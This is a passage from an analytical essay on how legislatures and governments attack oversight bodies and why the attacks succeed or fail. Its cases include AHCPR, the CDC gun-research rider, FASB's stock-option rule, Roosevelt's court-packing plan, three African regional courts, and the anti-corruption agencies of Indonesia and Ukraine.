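A body can provoke a budget cut even if it has no power to fine or forbid. The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR), part of the US health department, paid for studies of which treatments work and published guidelines that doctors could ignore. In a December 1994 guideline on acute low back pain, the agency advised against surgery for most patients and found little evidence for spinal fusion, a profitable operation that joins vertebrae.

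*The Messenger under Attack* (Deyo and colleagues, 1997) describes how an association of spine surgeons then criticised the guideline's methods and a lobbying group founded by a back surgeon urged Congress to close the agency. A manufacturer of screws used in spinal fusion sued to block publication. House Republicans proposed to end the agency's funding. The agency survived, but its budget fell from about $159 million in fiscal 1995 to $125 million in 1996, a cut of 21%.

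The surgeons were probably only part of the cause. *AHCPR and the Changing Politics of Health Services Research* (Gray, Gusmano and Collins, 2003) also points to the agency's association with President Clinton's failed health plan and to a new Republican majority that had promised to shrink the government. Because of the guideline, people who already wanted to cut the agency had a group of doctors on their side.

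In 1996 the agency stopped writing guidelines and instead funded evidence reviews that other organisations could turn into recommendations. Congress renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality in 1999, dropping the word "policy" from its name. Its budget recovered only after it gave up the guidelines that had caused the trouble, and had reached about $270 million by 2001.

Gun research took much longer to recover. In 1993 a study funded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, found that keeping a gun at home was associated with almost three times the risk of homicide there. The National Rifle Association, which lobbies for gun owners, accused the CDC of campaigning for gun control and tried to get Congress to close the agency's injury research centre.

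In 1996 Congress kept the centre but took $2.6 million from its budget, the amount the centre had spent on gun research the year before, and reserved that money for research on brain injuries. Congress also adopted a rider, named after Representative Jay Dickey, that forbids the CDC to use its injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control".

The Dickey Amendment does not mention research. But nobody at the CDC could be sure which findings a hostile legislator would call advocacy, and the $2.6 million cut suggested that a mistake might lead to another. The agency stopped funding almost all studies of gun injuries. In fiscal 2012, Congress extended the restriction to the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research.

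In 2018 Congress stated that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence, but provided no money for it. For fiscal 2020 it provided $25 million, split equally between the CDC and the NIH. After inflation, that was nearly six times what Congress had cut in 1996. The rider stayed in force, so its wording alone cannot explain the funding gap of more than 20 years. Dickey later regretted the rider's effect and in 2012 publicly called for more research.

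The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is a more doubtful case. Congress created it in 1972 to give legislators nonpartisan advice on science and technology, and stopped funding it in 1995, as Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* recounts. The office then cost about $22 million a year. People often describe the defunding as punishment for unwelcome expertise, and some Republicans did resent reports from the 1980s that questioned President Reagan's missile defence plan.

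Those reports were at least seven years old by 1995, and no later finding seems to have prompted the closure. The new Republican majority had promised to reduce Congress's own spending and was also cutting House committee staff by a third. Closing an office was a visible way to keep that promise. Critics also complained that the OTA's reports often arrived after Congress had made its decision. The OTA was not very independent either, since a board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, chose its studies. Old resentments may have left it with fewer defenders, but the evidence fits cost-cutting at least as well as backlash.

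### How often agencies close

Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so the office still exists in law, though it has no money or staff. Whether such a body counts as abolished depends on the definition, which is partly why estimates of how often agencies close vary widely.

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of the 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973. That is a loss of 15% over 50 years, or about one organisation in 300 each year. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found a much higher rate, with 62% of the agencies created since 1946 gone by 1997. If all of them had started in 1946, about 2% would have closed each year, roughly six times Kaufman's rate. The true rate was higher because many started later and had less time to close.

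The two studies looked at different agencies. Kaufman started with organisations that had already lasted until 1923 and compared that year with a later one, which missed any agency that opened and closed in between. Lewis followed new agencies from the start, including many that presidents and department heads had set up without a statute and could close just as easily.

They also disagreed about what counts as an ending. Kaufman counted an organisation as surviving if it remained recognisable under a new name or in a new department. Lewis's count of terminations includes agencies that disappeared in reorganisations, even if another office took over their work. By Kaufman's method, the AHCPR survived its change of name. If the PCAOB had moved into the SEC, Lewis would probably have recorded a termination, even if the same inspectors had kept checking the same audits. Peters and Hogwood (1988),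 in *The Death of Immortality*, found that the federal government replaced or reorganised agencies much more often than it ended their work outright.

Broad counts of abolished bodies are useful for measuring whether an organisation lasts, but narrow counts are better for measuring whether anyone still does its job. Whether the job is still done matters more to a company that wants to escape oversight, although a reorganisation can also weaken oversight by scattering experienced staff.

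Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reasoned that politicians wait before ending an agency because they learn whether it is worth keeping mostly from its failures, which are rare. Consistent with this, the risk of termination for agencies created after 1946 rose during their early years and fell later. A few quiet years at the start are therefore weak evidence that a new body is safe.

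In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design* (2004), Lewis also found that agencies with more protection from the president lasted longer. The protection may have helped them survive, or Congress may have given it to agencies that already had strong support.

None of these studies shows how often a costly ruling leads to abolition, because they record that an agency closed but not which decision, if any, turned legislators against it. They also miss attacks that stop short of closure. The CFPB would count as a survivor in all of them, even though its maximum budget was cut by nearly half.

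## Threats that change rulings without becoming law

Most court-curbing bills fail, and many never get a committee hearing. In 2015, after the Supreme Court upheld health insurance subsidies and legalised same-sex marriage, Senator Ted Cruz called for a constitutional amendment that would make the justices face elections. Nothing came of it. But a body under political pressure may soften its rulings, as California's privacy agency did with its rules on AI, even if no bill against it is likely to pass.

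The simplest reason for a regulator to soften a ruling in anticipation of backlash is that a small risk of a large loss can be worth avoiding. Suppose a regulator values its powers as much as 50 rulings. If issuing one ruling in full would raise the chance of losing those powers by more than two percentage points, the regulator does better to soften it. A legislature can therefore influence many rulings with a threat it would rarely carry out.

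This reasoning applies less well to the Supreme Court, because Congress rarely makes drastic changes to the Court's powers. Justices may still pay attention to bills that have no hope of passing, because the bills are evidence of public opinion.

### What a hopeless bill can tell a court

The Court depends on presidents, state officials and lower-court judges to carry out its judgments, and they can defy it more easily when the public has turned against it. Members of Congress, who have to win elections, may notice this change in opinion before the justices do. The political scientist Tom Clark built a model on this idea in *The Separation of Powers, Court Curbing, and Judicial Legitimacy* (2009).

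In the model, Congress knows whether the public would accept a bold ruling, but the Court does not. Congress decides whether to attack the Court, and the Court then chooses between a bold ruling and a restrained one. A bold ruling benefits the Court if the public accepts it and harms the Court equally if the public rejects it, while a restrained ruling neither benefits nor harms it. Congress always prefers restraint, but it also wants to take positions its voters like, so it is worse off if it attacks a popular Court or spares an unpopular one.

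| Situation | What Congress does | What the Court does |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasing voters matters to Congress at least as much as the ruling | Attacks only if the public has turned against the Court | Restrains itself after every attack |
| The ruling matters more, and the Court thinks it has probably lost public support | Always attacks | Always restrains itself |
| The ruling matters more, and the Court thinks it probably has public support | Attacks if the public has turned against the Court, and sometimes bluffs | Restrains itself after some attacks |

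Suppose, in the last situation, that the justices think there is a 20% chance they have lost public support. Congress attacks whenever they have lost it and bluffs in a quarter of the remaining cases, which make up another 20% of all cases. Half of all attacks are then bluffs, so an attack leaves the justices indifferent about whether to restrain themselves. If Congress bluffed any more often, the justices would ignore its attacks.

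In the model, attacks by a Court's ideological allies affect it most, because allies have little reason to bluff. If justices instead feared that a bill would pass, they would worry more about attacks by their opponents.

Clark also interviewed three Supreme Court justices and ten former law clerks, all anonymously, in 2006 and 2007. One justice thought that Congress, "especially the House", was better than the Court at judging public opinion. Another said that when the public is interested in a case, "we have to be careful not to reach too far". These remarks support the model's assumptions, but neither is an admission that a bill changed anyone's vote.

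### Court-curbing bills from 1877 to 2006

To test the model, Clark searched congressional records for every bill and proposed constitutional amendment introduced between 1877 and 2006 that would have restricted judicial power. The article charts the yearly count, which ranged from fewer than ten to dozens, but gives no total. Attacks in the late 1930s mostly concerned economic regulation, while those around 1980 concerned welfare and cultural disputes. Most bills targeted the courts' powers in general. A congressman told Clark that a narrow "scalpel" bill is easier to pass, but a broad "sledgehammer" gets more attention.

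Clark measured restraint by the number of federal laws the Court struck down in the following year. The model controlled for changes in the Court's membership and for whether the opposing party controlled Congress. Some versions also controlled for public support, which is harder to measure for the years before regular polling on the Court began in 1973.

The Court struck down fewer laws after years with more court-curbing bills. Clark's coefficients imply that going from no bills to ten roughly halves the number struck down. The Court struck down 284 federal laws over the whole period, and Clark estimates that it would have struck down another 143, or about one more a year, if Congress had introduced no such bills.

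The estimate depends on a formula that gives most of the weight to the first few bills. Five bills reduce the predicted number of laws struck down by 47%, and 25 bills reduce it by only 53%. Clark infers from this small difference that Congress already uses court-curbing bills about as fully as it can, but the formula largely guarantees that the difference will be small. The main finding does not depend on the formula, because Clark got similar results from a simple count of bills.

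The evidence that justices respond more to bills from their allies is weaker. Clark reports that bills had their strongest effect when the Court and Congress were politically aligned. But his figure for an opposing Congress combines the effect of the bills with a separate estimate of how many laws the Court strikes down when its opponents control Congress. Without that estimate, 25 bills are associated with 67% fewer laws struck down under an opposing Congress and 54% fewer otherwise. The difference is too imprecise to mean much, but it does not support the idea that justices listen more to their allies.

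Clark's yearly totals also cannot show what the justices did instead of striking down laws. Later research used the same count of bills but followed individual cases from 1953 to 2008. When a lower court had struck down a federal law, the Supreme Court was more likely to reverse and uphold the law if Congress had introduced many court-curbing bills the year before. When the lower court had upheld the law, the bills made no clear difference. The justices therefore seem to have been correcting lower courts as well as avoiding constitutional questions.

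These results support Clark's finding that restraint follows the bills, but not his account of the conditions under which it does. The effect was much the same whether public support for the Court was high or low. It also did not depend on the ideological distance between the Court and Congress, except at extreme distances, where it was no longer statistically significant. Jeffrey Segal, Chad Westerland and Stefanie Lindquist, however, reported in 2011 that the bills did not consistently discourage the justices from striking down laws.

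### Why restraint is hard to observe

In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled against public schools' use of the Pledge of Allegiance, which describes the United States as a nation "under God". Members of Congress responded with seven measures criticising the decision or urging the Supreme Court to overturn it, and four more that would have stripped federal courts of jurisdiction over the pledge. In 2004 the Supreme Court threw out the case because the father who had brought it did not have legal custody of his child.

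The justices may have been trying to avoid a fight with Congress, or they may simply have believed what they wrote about custody. Public anger may also have influenced them directly, in which case the bills reflected the pressure on them but didn't cause it.

The same problem affects the statistical studies. Lower-court decisions with weak legal reasoning could attract both hostile bills and reversals. The Court might also strike down unusually many laws in one year, prompting bills just as the number was about to fall back to normal. Clark mentions preliminary evidence that earlier decisions striking down laws do not necessarily drive the bills, which makes this second explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

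Some bodies hold back before they issue a ruling that anyone could attack, and a count of bills will miss this restraint. Written records seldom settle whether it occurred, as with the FTC, but anonymous interviews can help. In 2018 the political scientists Alyx Mark and Michael Zilis reported that some of the 26 lower-court judges they interviewed had adjusted their opinions because they were concerned about proposals against the courts. Public admissions are rarer, but an accounting board made one in 1995.

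### The accounting board's retreat

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) is a private body of seven full-time members that writes the accounting rules for American companies. The SEC has the legal authority to set these rules but has left most of the work to the board since 1973.

The dispute was about stock options, which let employees buy their company's shares later at a price fixed in advance. Technology companies short of cash often use options to make up for lower salaries. Under a 1972 rule, the cost of an ordinary option was the amount by which the share price exceeded the fixed price on the day the company granted it. If a company whose shares traded at $20 gave its staff a million options to buy at $20, the cost was zero, although investors would pay for such options because the share price might rise. If each option was worth $8, the company had given its staff options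 worth $8 million without reducing its reported profit.

In June 1993 FASB proposed to count this value as an expense. It received more than 700 letters, most of them opposed, according to the magazine CFO. The SEC Historical Society's *"Worthless" Stock Options* quotes a memo for a rally in Silicon Valley that accused "7 FASB Bureaucrats" of threatening employees' options. The six largest accounting firms and the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, also opposed the proposal, though they might have been expected to want clearer accounts.

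In 1991 Senator Carl Levin had pushed in the other direction with a bill to require companies to treat stock options as an expense, which was part of the reason FASB resumed work on the subject. But in 1993 Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill that would have cancelled FASB's proposal and made the SEC redo the whole standard-setting process. Dennis Beresford, then FASB's chairman, thought the bill would effectively have put the board out of business.

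In May 1994 Lieberman offered a milder, nonbinding resolution. Its text, *Amendment No. 1668* (1994) in the Congressional Record, warned of "grave economic consequences" and said the board should not change the existing rule "at this time". Its sponsors ranged from the liberal Paul Wellstone to the conservative Phil Gramm. The Senate passed it 88 to 9. Beresford called it a warning shot but worried more about Lieberman's bill.

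Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, had supported the board but now advised it not to risk its future. In December 1994 FASB gave up on requiring companies to count options as an expense. The standard it issued in October 1995 only encouraged them to do so. Companies that chose not to were required to disclose in a footnote how expensing the options would have affected their profits.

FASB (1995) said in an appendix that the dispute had "threatened the future of accounting standards setting in the private sector". The board still thought that options should count as an expense and that disclosure was not an adequate substitute. It chose disclosure to end the dispute, "not because it believes that solution is the best way" to improve accounting.

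FASB's retreat is about as clear as evidence of restraint gets, but fear of losing powers explains it better than Clark's model does. FASB already knew from the letters and rallies that the proposal was unpopular. It retreated because Lieberman's bill seemed likely to pass. Levitt later called his advice to retreat the biggest mistake of his eight years at the SEC. James Leisenring, one of two board members who voted against the retreat, also thought it was a mistake, but noted that no one had supported the board.

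### The second attempt

The energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Critics blamed stock options for giving executives a reason to keep share prices high by any means. The Congressional Research Service's *Accounting Reform After Enron* quotes Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, who testified in 2002 that options had "perversely created incentives to artificially inflate reported earnings".

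In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB and changed how FASB got its money. About a third of FASB's budget had come from voluntary contributions by accounting firms, their professional association and some 1,000 companies. The Act replaced these with compulsory fees on all public companies. Beresford thought this made FASB more independent of business but possibly less independent of politicians, because the SEC could now make trouble over the board's budget.

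FASB returned to stock options in March 2003, after members of Congress had written to it on both sides of the issue. PLANSPONSOR's *Congress Weighs in on Both Sides of Options Expensing* (2003) reported that 40 House members wanted to block a new rule, while another group, including Levin and Senator John McCain, urged the board to go ahead. Representatives David Dreier and Anna Eshoo of California then introduced a bill for a three-year moratorium while the SEC studied the economic effects. Robert Herz, FASB's new chairman, told a House subcommittee that this would set a dangerous precedent.

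The moratorium bill never reached a vote. In November 2003 Representative Richard Baker introduced a replacement, the *Stock Option Accounting Reform Act*, which would have made companies count only the options of their five highest-paid executives as an expense. It would also have delayed any new standard until the government had completed an economic study. The bill would have forbidden the SEC to recognise a standard that did not meet these conditions, so Congress did not need to give orders to a private board.

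A House committee approved Baker's bill by 45 votes to 13 in June 2004. Representative Barney Frank, a Democrat, objected that Congress would be setting a precedent for overruling FASB, the Los Angeles Times reported in *House Panel Votes to Limit Options Expensing*. Congress had voted to make FASB more independent only two years earlier. On 20 July the full House passed the bill by 312 to 111. Republicans voted for it by 197 to 22 and Democrats by 115 to 88, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 397*.

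The bill got no further. Richard Shelby, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, said that legislators should not interfere in the board's work, and CRN's *Tech Lobbyists Applaud Stock Option Vote* reported that he had stalled efforts to do so. Shelby had co-sponsored Lieberman's resolution ten years earlier. On 16 December 2004 FASB issued its final standard, which required companies to count all employee options as an expense. Public companies had to apply it to financial years starting after 15 June 2005, according to Accounting Today's *FASB stock comp rule ends decade-old debate*.

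### Who supported the bills

In *Why Do Politicians Intervene in Accounting Regulation?* (2020), Bischof, Daske and Sextroh studied the 154 House members who co-sponsored at least one of the two bills and the 97 who spoke publicly about the issue. They used past votes to measure each member's ideology. To measure connections to business, they used campaign contributions from political action committees (PACs), the funds through which American companies give money to candidates.

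Members who spoke about options got an average of 6.3% of their PAC money from the technology sector, compared with 4.3% for those who did not. Speakers who mentioned helping the technology industry got 9.2%. Members who talked about limiting executive pay were distinctly more liberal than the others but received about as much technology money.

Ideology became more important after the debate turned to executive pay in the spring of 2003. The moratorium bill's early supporters were mainly conservatives with connections to the affected companies, along with some liberals from California and Massachusetts. Baker's bill also attracted members who were more liberal, who had about the same business connections as the earlier sponsors but wanted to restrain executive pay. Baker gave these members a reason to support his bill by treating the top five executives differently, while still protecting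 most of the industry's options.

Bischof and colleagues cite a 2007 paper by David Farber, Marilyn Johnson and Kathy Petroni as evidence that companies contribute more when they have more to lose from a new accounting rule. *Lobbying and Opposition to SFAS No. 123(R)* (Gleason and Glendening, 2019) examined companies whose shareholders had proposed that they voluntarily count options as an expense. Companies resisted these proposals more when their chief executives had given more to the moratorium's co-sponsors. Gleason and Glendening infer that chief executives were protecting their own pay, although company PACs seemed more concerned with reported profits.

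None of this proves that contributions bought support, because companies tend to give to politicians who already agree with them. Hall and Miler found a similar pattern in lobbyists' contacts during the air pollution fight.

### What had changed

| | Retreat, 1993–95 | Success, 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|
| Large accounting firms | The six largest opposed the proposal | Ernst & Young and others supported it |
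| Council of Institutional Investors | Opposed | Supported |
| SEC chairman | Advised retreat | Supported the board |
| Companies already counting options as an expense | A few, after the 1995 standard | Nearly 300 by mid-2003 |
| Voluntary contributions | About a third of the budget | Replaced by compulsory fees |
| Senate | Passed a resolution against the proposal | Did not take up the House bill |

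In 2004, nearly three-quarters of the House members who voted still wanted to restrict the board. In the spatial model, the difference was that one veto player now preferred the board's standard, or at least wanted to leave the decision to the board. Shelby's position was probably easier to defend after Enron, with accountants and investors on the same side.

FASB's retreat may have helped it later. In 1995 it hoped companies would gradually adopt the better method without further orders, and that the footnotes would give investors useful figures. Few companies volunteered until the accounting scandals, but by 2003 those that had were strong evidence against the claim that the change would ruin them. One was Netflix, then a young DVD rental company, whose finance chief did not expect the change to make raising money harder.

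The new funding seems less important. During the 2008–2009 financial crisis, FASB's rules required banks to write down many assets to their current market prices, which reduced the capital they could report. Of the 139 House members who commented publicly on these rules, 134 criticized them. On 12 March 2009, members of a House subcommittee pressed Herz to act quickly. The board relaxed the rules three weeks later, within a deadline one of the members had proposed.

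FASB had the same chairman and the same compulsory fees as when it resisted the House in 2004. It may have been less clear this time that the board was right, because some regulators and academics also thought that prices in a panic poorly reflected what the assets were worth. But the fees did not stop the board from giving way without a vote in either chamber.

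## Why some attacks succeed and others fail

The Financial Accounting Standards Board gave up its rule on stock options in 1994 but withstood the same attack ten years later, after the Enron scandal had changed who supported the board. Few bodies face the same attack twice, so explaining why attacks succeed mostly means comparing different bodies. The best-known failure is Franklin Roosevelt's plan to enlarge the US Supreme Court, which seemed to have every political advantage.

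### Roosevelt's plan for the Supreme Court

By 1937 the Supreme Court had struck down several central laws of the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme against the Depression. Roosevelt had just won re-election in a landslide, and his party held 76 of the 96 seats in the Senate. On 5 February he asked Congress for the power to appoint an extra justice for each sitting justice aged 70 or over who had served at least ten years. Six of the nine justices qualified, so the Court could have grown to 15.

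Congress can change the size of the Court by ordinary law, but many Democrats disliked the plan. Some were conservatives who had tired of the New Deal. Others supported the New Deal but feared what a later president might do with the same power. Senior members of the House Judiciary Committee kept the bill in committee, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Fox News' *Judge Jackson expected to receive questions on court packing* recounts that the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee delayed the hearings.

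The delay gave opponents time to attack Roosevelt's reasons. He had presented the plan as help for elderly judges who could not keep up with their work, but Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes produced records showing that the Court was up to date. In May the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 10 to 8 against the bill. According to HistoryNet, seven of those who signed the committee's report were Democrats. The committee objected first that the bill would achieve none of its stated aims, and then that it would use force against the judges.

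Joseph Robinson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, tried to rescue a milder version of the bill that would have added justices more slowly. Some senators had promised him their votes out of personal loyalty, but he died on 14 July. Eight days later the Senate voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee, with orders to remove everything about the Supreme Court, as the Manawatu Standard's *President Defeated* (1937) reported.

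By then the Court was no longer blocking the New Deal. On 29 March it upheld a state minimum wage law by five votes to four, although it had struck down a similar one the year before. It upheld the National Labor Relations Act in April and the Social Security Act in May. Willis Van Devanter, one of the New Deal's firmest opponents on the Court, announced his retirement the same month. Congress had made retiring more attractive by passing a separate bill that guaranteed retired justices full pay. The Senate passed it by 76 to 4 on 26 February, according to Voteview's *75th Congress > Senate > Vote 15*.

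Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt's threat caused the change. The justices voted privately on the minimum wage case in December 1936, about seven weeks before he announced the plan. Justice Owen Roberts, whose vote decided the case, sided with the law then, so the plan cannot have changed his mind. The legal historian Barry Cushman traces the Court's shift to earlier decisions and better-drafted laws. William Leuchtenburg, a New Deal historian, gives more weight to political pressure. Such pressure could still have mattered, because Roosevelt's landslide re-election came before the December vote, and the justices heard the labour case only after he had announced his plan.

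It is also unclear how much the Court's change of course contributed to the plan's defeat. Opponents had begun to organise in February, before any of the new rulings, so the rulings cannot fully explain it. But the committee's vote was close, and the political scientist Gregory Caldeira found that the justices' actions that spring affected public support for the plan. By June, 59% of Americans opposed it, according to a Gallup poll cited by HistoryNet. Democrats who only wanted the New Deal to survive no longer needed to vote for an unpopular bill. In terms of the spatial model, the Court had moved its rulings closer to what Congress would accept, so a law against the Court was no longer worth the effort.

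Roosevelt's court-packing bill failed, but he still got the rulings he wanted. The attack was therefore a failure only if its aim was to change the Court itself rather than its decisions.

### Three African courts

*Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa* (Alter, Gathii and Helfer, 2016) draws on more than 50 interviews to compare attacks on three regional courts. Governments, not legislatures, led these attacks, and they acted through treaty changes. The comparison is still useful because each court was only a few years old and heard cases that individuals brought directly against governments. In each region, changing the court's powers required a consensus of the member governments.

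In June 2008 the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) found the Gambia responsible for torturing a journalist, ordered his release and awarded him $100,000. A year later it refused to dismiss a second journalist's case. In September 2009 the Gambia proposed six changes to the court's rules. One would have required people to go through their own country's courts first. Another would have limited human rights cases to treaties that the accused country had ratified, and the Gambia had not ratified the United Nations convention against torture.

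Officials at the ECOWAS commission, the community's secretariat, told lawyers and human rights groups about the proposals and the meeting to consider them. Eleven groups issued a joint statement, and two organisations asked the court for an emergency order to stop the changes. A committee of legal experts recommended against the proposals, and the region's justice ministers agreed in October. The court kept all its powers, but years later the Gambia was still ignoring its judgments in both journalists' cases.

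Kenya moved much faster against the East African Court of Justice. On 27 November 2006 the court stopped Kenya's nominees from taking their seats in the regional legislature, because Kenya had divided the seats among its political parties instead of holding the election the treaty required. Kenya first tried to abolish the court, but Uganda and Tanzania, then the only other members, refused. It also pressed the court's two Kenyan judges to withdraw from the case and threatened to accuse them of corruption if they did not.

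Changing the treaty worked better. Kenya's attorney general drafted the amendments himself, ministers approved them on 8 December, and the three countries' leaders endorsed them on 14 December, 17 days after the ruling. The amendments added an appeals chamber, gave private parties only two months to file a case and created new grounds for removing judges. In 2008 the court held that the governments had broken the treaty by failing to consult the public, but it let the amendments stand.

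Kenya still had to hold a proper election in 2007, because its neighbours would not help it escape the ruling. The court then began hearing human rights cases, although the treaty had not yet given it that power. Its appeals judges have used the two-month limit to dismiss several of these cases.

Zimbabwe took years to defeat the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), but it won far more. In November 2008 the tribunal ruled that President Robert Mugabe's seizure of white-owned farms discriminated by race and that Zimbabwe owed the farmers compensation. When Zimbabwe ignored the ruling, the judges held the country in contempt and reported it to the other SADC governments. Zimbabwe replied that the tribunal had never legally existed, because too few states had ratified the agreement that set it up. A legal expert hired by SADC rejected this argument.

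Mugabe stopped the judges' reappointment without having to persuade the other leaders, because it required every government's consent and he withheld his. In August 2010 the leaders failed to renew the terms of five judges, which left four, too few to accept new cases. Justice ministers proposed compromises that would have kept individuals' access to the tribunal, but Mugabe blocked them. In 2014 the leaders adopted a new protocol that covers only disputes between states.

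A consensus rule normally protects a court, since any government can block a change to its powers. But the rule left the SADC tribunal vulnerable, because the tribunal needed new appointments to keep working and any government could block those too. ECOWAS judges stay in office until governments replace them, so the Gambia could not have disabled their court by blocking appointments, as Mugabe did with the tribunal. An agency that depends on yearly appropriations is vulnerable in a similar way, while one with a funding formula keeps receiving money unless the legislature changes the formula.

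Alter and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to how the secretariats acted and how well the courts' supporters could mobilise. West African officials followed the consultation rules, which gave supporters time to mobilise. East African officials let Kenya skip those rules, and the SADC secretariat increasingly excluded supporters. The researchers doubt that the Gambia lost only because it was weak. It had asked for the least of the three governments, and other West African governments, including Nigeria's, faced cases in the same court and had their own reasons for wanting to restrain it.

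Differences in the attackers' influence still fit the outcomes about as well. Kenya had the strongest economy in its region, and many African leaders admired Mugabe for his part in ending white rule, while few wanted to defend the Gambia's president. Three cases are too few to tell the two explanations apart. The sequence of events in West Africa is better evidence for the researchers' view, because lawyers there reached the decisive meeting as a result of officials telling them about it.

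### Indonesia and Ukraine

The legislatures of Indonesia and Ukraine rushed through laws against anti-corruption agencies with their presidents' support, and large protests followed in both countries. The Indonesian law has lasted seven years, but the Ukrainian one lasted only nine days.

Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission (KPK) had the power to tap phones, search premises and prosecute politicians. It had named 23 sitting members of parliament as suspects, according to a campaign group cited in The Christian Science Monitor's *Indonesian students, police clash over corruption law protests*. Legislators had tried before to revise the KPK's founding law. President Joko Widodo rejected their plan in June 2015, as The Jakarta Post's *Jokowi rejects House plan* (2015) reported, and in February 2016 he and House leaders agreed to postpone the revision.

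Widodo gave way in September 2019. Ghaliya and Tehusijarana (2019), in *House declaws KPK in dubious process*, report that the House took four minutes to adopt the bill as its own proposal on 4 September. Widodo agreed to negotiations on 11 September, and the House passed the law on 17 September after five meetings, only two of them open to the public. The reporters saw about 100 members in the chamber, although 290 had signed the attendance list and the quorum was 281. Members approved the law by voice, so there is no tally of votes.

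The law created a supervisory board and required the KPK to get the board's permission for wiretaps, searches and seizures. Verfassungsblog's *Reinstating Corruption* points out that the president alone appointed the board's members. The law also placed the KPK in the executive branch, turned its staff into civil servants and narrowed the range of cases it could take.

On 24 September students protested in Jakarta and other cities, and security forces fired tear gas outside parliament, according to RSIS's *Indonesia's KPK* (2019). Parliament postponed a new criminal code that the students also opposed, but it left the KPK law unchanged. Widodo said he would consider suspending the law by emergency regulation but never suspended it. It took effect without his signature, as the constitution allows after 30 days.

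Judges later undid one part of the attack. In May 2021 the Constitutional Court struck down the board's power over wiretaps, searches and seizures, and required the KPK only to notify the board within 14 working days. The same decision left the KPK in the executive branch (Constitutional Court of Indonesia, *Supervisory Board Cannot Interfere with KPK's Judicial Authority*, 2021). In August the court also upheld the change that made KPK staff civil servants. At the end of September dozens of employees, including the prominent investigator Novel Baswedan, lost their jobs because they had failed the civics test required for the change.

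Widodo, now out of office, said in February 2026 that he favoured restoring the old law, and he blamed the House for the 2019 law. Several parties replied that his own ministers had negotiated it (Dirgantara and Prabowo, *Political parties refute Jokowi's claim about 2019 KPK Law revisions*, 2026). A deputy speaker told Okezone that the House had received no proposal to restore the old law (*Wakil Ketua DPR Tegaskan Tak Ada Usulan Revisi UU KPK*, 2026). The 2019 law was still in force in November 2026.

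Ukraine's National Anti-Corruption Bureau investigates senior officials, and a separate specialised prosecutor's office takes its cases to court. In July 2025 the security service searched both bodies' premises. On 22 July parliament voted 263 to 13 to place them under the prosecutor general, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed the law the same day, according to OSW's *Ukraine* (2025). Legislators had inserted the changes into another bill before its second reading. The law allowed the prosecutor general to take cases away from the bureau and close cases against top officials.

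The law set off the largest protests since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Newswav's *Ukrainian parliament approves law to restore independence of anti-graft watchdogs* (2025) reported that the European Union and international rights groups also objected. Ukraine was applying to join the EU and needed Western money to fight Russia, so European criticism carried a threat even when unstated.

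Zelenskyy sent parliament a new bill, which passed by 331 to 0 on 31 July. His own party, which had put forward the first law, supplied 214 of the votes, according to Pohorilov and Strashkulych (2025), in *Ukrainian parliament approves law on restoring independence for key anti-corruption agencies*. The reversal was almost complete, but ZMINA's *Ukrainian parliament supported the return of NABU and SAP independence* (2025) reports that the security service still had to check employees with access to state secrets within six months. The bureau could work again, and in November 2025 the president's chief of staff resigned after it searched his home.

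Zelenskyy credited public opinion for the reversal, but most presidents would prefer that explanation to admitting foreign pressure. The protests and the EU's objections came in the same week, so nobody can tell which mattered more. Indonesia's experience suggests that protests alone may not be enough, since the students there had no backing from an outside power that could withhold anything comparable.

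### Which causes fit the cases

| Possible protection | Cases that fit | Cases that do not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Organised beneficiaries and other supporters | ECOWAS court, Ukraine | SADC Tribunal, KPK in 2019 |
| Someone able to veto the attack | Supreme Court in 1937, KPK in 2015 and 2016, the plan to abolish the East African court | SADC Tribunal, where the attacker used the veto |
| Outside funders | Ukraine | SADC Tribunal |
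| A good reputation | Supreme Court in 1937 | KPK in 2019 |
| Time to organise before the decision | Supreme Court in 1937, ECOWAS court; the East African court and the KPK lacked it and lost powers | SADC Tribunal, which lost slowly; Ukraine, where supporters won after a rushed vote |

Veto points are the best-supported explanation. The KPK is especially useful evidence because legislators had wanted to weaken it for years and Widodo was president each time they tried. They failed while he refused and succeeded once he agreed. The Senate parliamentarian's advice had an effect similar to a refusal when Congress tried to abolish the audit board in 2025. But a refusal explains how an attack failed better than it explains why, and Widodo's change of mind remains unexplained. The other causes probably matter mainly because they influence the people who can block an attack.

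Organised supporters appeared in nearly every case, even when the body lost. They differed in when they learned of the attack and whom they could reach. West African lawyers could speak to the experts before they decided, while East African lawyers had to challenge amendments that three governments had already adopted. The crowds in Jakarta and Kyiv are harder to explain with Olson's theory, because the benefits of fighting corruption are spread across a whole country. A sudden, visible attack may still bring crowds out for a few weeks, but that would probably not have helped the SADC Tribunal, which ran out of judges over several years.

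Foreign money can also hurt the body it is meant to protect. European donors had pressed SADC to create a credible tribunal, but their earlier support did not save it. Some of the tribunal's defenders depended on foreign funding, which made it easier for Mugabe to dismiss them as agents of the West. The East African Law Society, by contrast, was funded by compulsory dues from the region's lawyers. The EU had more influence in Kyiv because Ukraine still needed things the EU could withhold.

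Public trust seems to protect an oversight body less than its supporters might hope. Damazo-Santos (2019), in *Indonesian anti-graft agency's wings clipped as lawmakers pass controversial amendments*, described the KPK as the country's most trusted state institution on the day it lost its powers. Ura and Wohlfarth similarly found that Congress strips more jurisdiction when the public has more confidence in the Supreme Court. If an agency is popular because it catches politicians, those politicians have a reason to act against it.

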